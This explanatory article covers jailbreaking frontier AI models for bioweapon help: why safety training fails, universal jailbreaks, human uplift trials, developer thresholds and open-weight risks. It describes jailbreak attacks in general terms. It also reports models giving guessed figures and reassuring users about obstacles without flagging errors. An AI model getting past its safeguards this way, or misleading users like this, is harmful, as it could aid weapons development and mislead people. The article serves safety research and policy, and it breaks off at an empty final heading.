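# Jailbreaking frontier AI models for dangerous biology, and how developers guard against it

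## What does it mean to jailbreak a model for dangerous biology?

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model give help that its developer built it to refuse. For dangerous biology, that help is technical guidance that could bring someone closer to a biological weapon. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The leading ones, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are proprietary, and people can use them only through the developer's service or a partner's, so the developer can monitor, change or withdraw access. Developers also use safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse. Someone who jailbreaks a model gets past the safeguards through the input alone, without breaking into the company's computers or altering the model. The sections below cover published results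 and leave out methods for evading safeguards or working with pathogens.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting what comes next in a very large collection of documents. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge. The documents include scientific papers, books and online discussions, so models also learn virology and genetic engineering, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

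Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an influential paper from OpenAI, used people's rankings of model outputs to fine-tune GPT-3, making it more likely to produce the kind of answer people had ranked highly. Human judges preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training had changed which of its possible answers the smaller model tended to give, since it can hardly have contained more knowledge than the larger one.

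Developers train refusal in much the same way, by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests. They can also train it to give a limited answer. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to refuse explicitly harmful requests and to answer more ambiguous biology questions in general terms, without step-by-step instructions or help with laboratory problems.

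A trained refusal is a tendency, and the wording of a request can change whether the model refuses. This tendency is stored in the same parameters as the model's other behaviors, alongside the knowledge from pretraining. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor GPT-3.5, which is a large improvement but doesn't mean that GPT-4 always refused. Developers now also add separate systems around the model, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category. Classifiers also learn from examples and make mistakes.

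### Why refusals fail

The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two general causes.

One reason jailbreaks can work is known as competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but some inputs make them conflict, so that the model's training to follow instructions favours an answer while its safety training favours a refusal. Training does not guarantee that the model will refuse. The outcome depends on how strongly each tendency has developed and how the input triggers them.

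The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining uses a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training does. A model therefore acquires abilities in situations for which it has seen few or no examples of refusing. In those situations it may understand a harmful request and answer it, because its refusal training did not carry over.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building attacks from them and trying them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards in order to find weaknesses), and a larger set of 317 that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests evaluated, including all 32 from the red teaming, which were the kind that safety training was supposed to handle.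 The models are long out of date, and the bar for success was low, since any on-topic response counted, whether or not it was accurate. This matters a good deal in biology, because a model can fail to refuse and still give no useful information.

If a hypothesis suggests an attack and the attack works, that is decent evidence for the hypothesis, though it does not show that the hypothesis covers every case. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as still not well enough understood.

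The hypothesis predicts that making models bigger will not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what the developer trains for, which doesn't change with size. Mismatched generalisation could even get worse, because a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover. Later testing fits this fairly well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported on a competition in which people attacked many different models. More capable models were only modestly harder to break, and the large gains in robustness came from companies that had invested specifically in safeguards.

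No developer claims to have eliminated jailbreaks. Researchers described attacks of this general kind on neural networks more than a decade ago, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) noted that the company still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it suspected that perfect resistance is not currently possible for any provider. It aimed instead to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce.

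### Single slips and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak's severity depends heavily on how much it unlocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into grades. A minor jailbreak unlocks something the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour and little else. A universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic drew up these grades for cybersecurity, but the reasoning also applies to biology.

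*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, gives the fullest definition for weapons-related science. It defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. In effect, the model no longer has safeguards in that domain. A screenshot of a chatbot saying something offensive is evidence of a single failure, but only weak evidence that anyone has a universal jailbreak.

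Universal jailbreaks are worrying because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues set out three conditions for a model to make a large difference to such a person. The information must be reliably accurate, because a non-expert usually cannot check it. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up. And its answers must be detailed and correct, well beyond general knowledge.

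Breadth matters so much because a project can depend on many answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a project depends on thirty questions, and that a jailbreak has a 90% chance of working on each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it works on all thirty at the first attempt is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Real failures are not independent, and real attackers can try again, but trying again only helps when they notice the failure. A novice will notice a refusal but may miss an error in one important detail of a confident answer.

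Testers measure whether a jailbreak is "universal" in different ways. Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten forbidden questions and looked for a jailbreak that could draw answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Anthropic's public contest in February 2025 used eight questions. Two entrants obtained detailed answers to all eight, but the company judged that their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's criteria for universality. Reports that a model was or was not universally jailbroken are therefore hard to compare without knowing the test. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that universal jailbreaks had worked on some leading models in its tests but not on others.

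This focus on breadth assumes an attacker who needs help with nearly everything. Someone who already has most of the skills might need only one or two answers, and could judge whether they were right. A draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published by Anthropic in 2026, gives higher scores to broader techniques, partly because they are more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. But assessors can also raise the rating of a narrow technique if a single output is severe enough. The same exception seems right for biology.

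### Why biology gets special attention

General-purpose models can assist with many kinds of crime, and developers also work to prevent their use for fraud, malware and influence operations. But biology has an unusual place in developers' plans. Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that frontier developers had published by July 2025 and found that all of them referred to biological risk.

The main reason is the possible scale of harm. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first exposes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks, covers biological and chemical threats together but puts the biological evaluations first because the potential severity is higher. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It considers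 that a new agent that was both highly lethal and easily transmitted could kill millions. These estimates describe how bad an attack could be and don't include its probability. Anthropic places the whole subject among low-probability, high-impact scenarios.

Another reason is that lack of knowledge has been one barrier to misuse. Much of the relevant information is already public, but it is scattered, contradictory and sometimes wrong, and a website cannot help a reader whose experiment has failed. A capable model can select the relevant information, explain it and adapt it to the reader's problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI systems can lower barriers of expertise in this way, and that they can supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally gain only by working in a laboratory. Some material barriers have also fallen for reasons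 unrelated to AI, as DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard equipment easier to buy.

Experts still disagree about how much of the bottleneck is knowledge. A jailbreak gives an attacker access to what a model can explain, but the attacker must still acquire equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Some experts think these obstacles would stop most novices. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) find that the measured benefit of AI to users has so far been mainly in digital tasks, and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier.

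### The dual-use problem

It is also hard to decide which biology questions a model should refuse, because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against. A vaccine developer and someone planning an attack could ask about growing that pathogen in identical words. The problem also arises outside infectious disease. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

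A developer who blocks all such questions also blocks vaccine work, but answering them all means trusting every user's intentions. An attacker can exploit that trust without stealing anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the threat in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) as misuse of systems that malicious people have accessed legitimately. Biology differs from subjects where a harmful request is easy to recognise once it is understood, because a safeguard can interpret a biology request correctly and still lack the most important fact, which is what the person intends to do with the answer.

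### Three kinds of user

It helps to keep three people in mind.

The first is a novice with bad intent. OpenAI's framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and its "High" threshold applies to a model that could give such a person meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Novices need the most help from a model and are least able to check its answers, so a universal jailbreak is most useful to them. They would also have to turn written instructions into working laboratory practice.

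A trained scientist with bad intent presents a different problem. OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Chan and colleagues expect experts working in their own field to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and experts from neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Such people can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. They may also belong to an organised group, or to a state programme with its own laboratories, where even a modest gain could have serious consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly helps novices gain new abilities, and while that debate is unsettled, developers have reason to guard against both.

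Legitimate scientists, whom developers most want to help, ask many of the same questions as malicious ones, so they are among the people most hindered when safeguards are too broad. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues that biological security gains most when responsible defenders have advanced AI, provided that safeguards develop alongside it. Developers can help these scientists through trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends such programmes as models become more scientifically capable, with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes the restrictions. Vetting supplies some of the information about identity and purpose that a prompt lacks. It is weaker against insiders with genuine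 posts and harmful intentions, who may pass the same checks as their colleagues.

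## How much would a successful jailbreak help an attacker?

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on what researchers call uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available resources, such as the internet. An attacker who got past a model's safeguards but received only what a patient reader could find with a search engine would save some time and gain little else.

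To measure uplift, researchers usually compare two groups of people doing the same task, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and a model. Developers often remove the model's safeguards for these tests so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Graders then score the work, preferably without knowing which group produced it.

The result is roughly an upper limit on how much a jailbreak would help people like the participants. They get unrestricted answers from the start, whereas an attacker has to find a jailbreak and keep it working, and may get worse answers with it. The model would also have answered some of the attacker's questions without a jailbreak. But a real attacker could be more skilled, more determined or in less of a hurry than the participants, and the limit could be higher for such a person.

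Developers have published few human uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Anthropic's planning trial

The Anthropic trial tested planning. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the control group, which had only the internet, scored 25%. The group that also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Participants with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points.

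Opus 4 users scored 63%, about 2.5 times the control group's 25%. Anthropic reports a ratio of 2.53, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. It had set 2.8 as the ratio at which a model would need the company's stronger tier of safeguards, known as ASL-3. With a control score of 25%, that corresponds to a score of 70%. The stated margin puts the score of Opus 4 users between 50% and 76%, or a ratio between 2.0 and 3.0, so the trial cannot show whether the model reached the threshold. The control score is also uncertain, and if it had been 22%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution.

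A ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. No plan can score above 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 4 if the control group scores 25%, and it can't reach 2.8 if the control group scores 40%.

The larger difficulty is that the score counts marks on a rubric, so a plan with 2.5 times as many marks does not make an attacker 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Every participant using Opus 4 made critical errors that would stop the plan from working. A plan can earn 63% of the marks and still have no chance of working as written, because the steps of a real project depend on one another.

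However, someone with months to spare might find and correct those errors. Anthropic also reported that users of its Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group. It cited a 2023 experiment with a similar design, in which researchers found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. The difference seems to have emerged as models improved.

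Anthropic has not repeated this trial on its most capable models. It reserves the trial for weaker ones, where the result could decide which safeguards apply. But it has run other planning trials with more qualified people. For the April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document that accompanies the model), Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a full protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

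Small differences between models in these results deserve little weight, because the schedule may matter as much as the model. Participants in an earlier round, using the older Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. But they had four days to do the 16 hours of work, one more than the later groups.

In a companion trial, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview designing a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders judged that none of the ten plans both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. In some cases the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem. In a separate exercise, specialists in weapons defence and virology could consistently use the same model to reach largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies people's existing abilities. Several specialists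 felt that it helped most in the areas they knew least about, though one cautioned that people may simply fail to notice its errors outside their own field.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Planning trials end with a written plan, which an attacker would still have to carry out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps with laboratory work, a randomised trial that Anthropic co-sponsored through the Frontier Model Forum. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that stood in for the skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

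The team gave participants goals and an equipped laboratory, but no protocols or technical guidance. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Those in the model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

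The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result is poor evidence that models made no difference.

Other measurements weakly suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was just short of conventional statistical significance, but the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical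 task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

Gains of that size do not necessarily build up over a long project. The same analysis put the ratio for the three core tasks together at only 1.32. If the tasks were independent and each was 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of finishing all three would be almost 2.9 times as high. But the tasks are not independent, and a novice who is stuck on the hardest one gains nothing from having finished the others sooner.

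The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. But it stopped after 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about a month of full-time work, and a determined attacker could continue for much longer. The models tested are also now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

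### Novices at a computer

Results were very different for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with models or without them. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

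The researchers also had scores from experts working without models on four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes this result a little less striking. The sample was also small, and the participants knew which condition they were in. A few of them came across some of the questions online, so the team stopped collecting data early on one set.

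About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. If they were right, a jailbreak would have added little for problems like these in 2025, because the models already gave most of the help without one.

The interval for the laboratory estimate ends at 2.62 and the one for the computer estimate begins at 2.63, so they do not quite overlap. The exact figures deserve little weight because the studies measured different things, but the difference between the estimates is probably not due to chance.

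Part of the explanation is that a novice can pass on a model's answer to a written question without understanding it. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so some participants would have done better by copying the model's answers. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which a novice can't copy from a model. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work being done.

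Novices also struggled to catch the models' mistakes. One laboratory task required exact genetic sequences and matching reagents, and the models frequently got these wrong in ways an expert might have noticed. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

How people used the models may also matter, although the evidence for this is weaker. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The gap between the two settings might still narrow if novices were better at questioning models, or if models were better at detecting what novices had misunderstood.

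### Is hands-on skill still the main barrier?

Those who think tacit knowledge remains the main barrier can point to the laboratory trial, where more than nine in ten participants failed to finish the core tasks, with or without a model, even though they had paid time, a working laboratory and the right materials. Anthropic similarly says of its own protocol trial that even a protocol with a perfect score would leave a large gap between having the instructions and carrying them out, because the procedure is difficult for experts as well.

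But some evidence suggests that novices acquire hands-on skill more easily than experts assume. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some of them with Claude. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. In the larger trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor.

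When novices succeed with the internet alone, the barrier is lower than people thought, but jailbreaks are not the reason. A study shows that models lower the barrier only if the group with a model does better than the group without one. Nearly everyone failed the hardest tasks, and the best evidence of an advantage so far comes from cell culture, where the difference was moderate.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists, and 70% believe AI already meaningfully raises the risk that someone will develop a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. In their view, the chief danger is that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled groups and states. These views deserve some weight, but the forecasts made for the laboratory trial are a reason for caution.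 Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the large effect they expected did not appear.

Current evidence suggests that lack of hands-on skill is the stronger barrier for a novice attempting a whole project, and that a model gives real but modest help with lab work. This evidence comes from mid-2025 models and from people who had only four hours of training in using them. The conclusion applies much less to a trained scientist, who already has the skills.

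### The thresholds developers use

Developers have to decide how much protection a model needs before these questions are settled, so they use capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and to deploy them. OpenAI's "High" level in biology is close to CB-1, since it also concerns known threats and people with basic training.

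The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the human expertise whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic's test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to get from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programmes, and suggests that there might be hundreds of such specialists worldwide.

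The current wording of CB-2 took effect on 26 May 2026. Before then, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to produce weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that many existing models met this definition if it was read very literally, because they already made such teams more productive. It said that it had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic described the revision as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of policy changes.

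The new wording is defensible, since a threshold that almost any useful model crosses cannot guide decisions. But it also raised the threshold as Anthropic's models were getting closer to the old one. A model that made a team of weapons scientists twice as fast could have counted as significant help under the old wording, but it no longer counts if the team still needs its specialist. OpenAI's "Critical" level is broader because it includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, even if they don't replace the expert. Anthropic's revision also lowered the threshold in one way, since a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19 to qualify.

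Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities, and it reached the same view of the later Claude Mythos 5.1. The company says it is hard to be confident that any model has passed CB-1, so it assumes as a precaution that these models have.

### The judgement on Mythos 5.1

The fullest public example of a CB-2 decision is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

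Much of the evidence was expert opinion. Specialists worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means its insights are comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it 0. No expert in any of these exercises has yet given a model a 4. The reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and that it gave figures that turned out to be guesses. It also tended to reassure users about practical obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew enough to object caught more of the errors, while the others carried them forward.

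An exercise by Anthropic and Frontier Design Group pointed the other way. It paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is weak evidence about weapons because there were only five teams and the task was defensive. It still bears directly on CB-2, because it suggests that a model can make up for much of a specialist's advantage in planning.

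Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. Such ratings are slow to collect, and the reviewers doubted that they could keep up with faster-moving capabilities. They also noted that Anthropic had added no automated tests for CB-2 since May.

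The reviewers' most technical objection concerned a test in which the model designs genetic sequences from a small amount of data. Anthropic compared the model's results with those of 57 skilled people, who had two to three hours each. It limited the model to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The reviewers estimated that, at market prices, the people had received two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so the limit may have hidden some of Mythos 5.1's ability. If so, the test is less reassuring, but this would not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

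The reviewers were most concerned that no independent body had checked the judgement. Outside organisations had helped run some of the biology tests, and Anthropic had given outsiders an early version of the model to examine for other dangers, but it disclosed no third-party assessment of the overall chemical and biological risk. The reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see the unpublished data, question the company and publish a conclusion. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had already done this for one of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, but the reviewers saw no sign that the company planned the same for system cards. If Anthropic has misjudged Mythos 5.1, the immediate effect on its safeguards would be limited, because it had already restricted the model's help with dual-use biology research, as it had for Mythos 5.

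## Why does this differ from the risk of a weaker model run locally?

Anthropic can restrict Mythos 5.1 because it controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Someone with harmful intentions can try to jailbreak a strong proprietary model, or download a weaker open-weight one that nobody supervises.

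| | Jailbroken proprietary model | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The strongest available | Some months behind on general tests |
| Between the user and the answer | Refusal training, classifiers and account checks | Refusal training, which users can remove |
| Logging | The developer can record and review use | The developer sees nothing |
| Repair | One update reaches every user | Old copies keep the weakness |
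| Withdrawal | The developer can close an account or take down the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

Open-weight models usually come with some refusal training, but less than the most cautious proprietary models. SecureBio tested 52 models on BioTIER, a set of biology questions written by experts. The set includes 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Proprietary models varied widely, but the most cautious refused almost all of the 398. The most cautious open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%, according to the accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026). A user would not have needed a jailbreak for more than half of the questions. The benchmark counts refusals and does not grade the answers, so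 some answers may have been useless.

The 47.1% also applies only to the model as OpenAI published it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that users can train away a model's refusals and then publish the altered version. One skilled team can do this work for everyone else. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models.

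Logging matters because a long project gives a developer many chances to notice misuse, while the developer of a model running on someone else's computer has none. Suppose an attacker sends thirty harmful requests and monitoring has a 5% chance of flagging each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. In practice the chances are not independent, since a jailbreak that escapes notice once will probably escape it again.

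A developer can fix a weakness in a proprietary model for everyone who uses it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but a malicious user has no reason to install it. A developer can also withdraw a proprietary model. In 2026, as SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recounts, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline worldwide after the US Commerce Department reportedly gave it 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic later restored the model. No government could have enforced such an order for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

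The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the table. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers. Some proprietary developers let customers train a model further, and Tse and colleagues note that this can weaken its safeguards.

The largest open-weight models also take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk from these models. This barrier weakens as smaller models improve. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year.

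### How far behind are open-weight models?

On general tests, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best proprietary one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes to track progress over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures count only publicly available models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

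Other estimates of the general gap are a little longer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favour of open models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

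Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that these models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This may be because some developers train their models on material close to the public questions. If so, the longer estimate better predicts how a model would do on an unfamiliar problem.

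The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a larger gap in cybersecurity than overall. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that its result does not carry over to other abilities.

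As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable lag for biology. The clearest direct comparison dates from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI examined a worst case in which someone deliberately adapts the model for biological misuse, and compared its abilities with other models'. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier proprietary model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. It also reports that leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, and that the best open-weight and proprietary models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

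By that comparison, OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b added little to what people could already download. But the same result suggests that open-weight models had almost caught up on this kind of question over a year ago. Two models that score about the same on written questions may also differ a good deal in how well they guide someone through weeks of work.

More recent evidence shows that a proprietary model was ahead of open-weight models in spring 2026, but doesn't show by how many months. In April, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52.0% on a test of practical virology, higher than every human expert who had taken it and every other model SecureBio had tested, including leading open-weight models. A lag of several months in biology seems likely, but the published evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish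 a three-month lag from a ten-month one.

### Why the gap is a delay

A four-month gap means that open-weight models can now do roughly what proprietary models could do four months ago. If the pattern continues, a model about as capable as today's Claude Fable 5.2 will be available to download in the spring of 2027. The best proprietary models will probably be stronger by then, so the gap can stay the same size even though open-weight models eventually gain every ability that only proprietary models have today.

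Claude Opus 4 shows how short the delay can be. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with the precautionary ASL-3 safeguards. On 25 July, 64 days later, Alibaba published the weights of a model that scores 145.8 on the Epoch AI index, compared with 143.4 for Opus 4. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be about equally capable, but by April 2026 Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. The index measures general ability, so these scores do not establish that either open-weight model matches Opus 4 in biology. They do suggest that Anthropic kept that level of general ability behind safeguards for months at most.

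The gap on any one day depends on release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka found launch-day gaps of 71 to 175 days for several other flagship models. Launch-day figures understate the average gap because they measure it just after a new open-weight model has narrowed it.

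The delay would be much longer if developers stopped publishing their strongest weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A developer can also hold back a model it considers too dangerous, but every leading developer of open-weight models would have to do the same, because a single release makes an ability available everywhere.

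### Does a jailbreak weaken the model?

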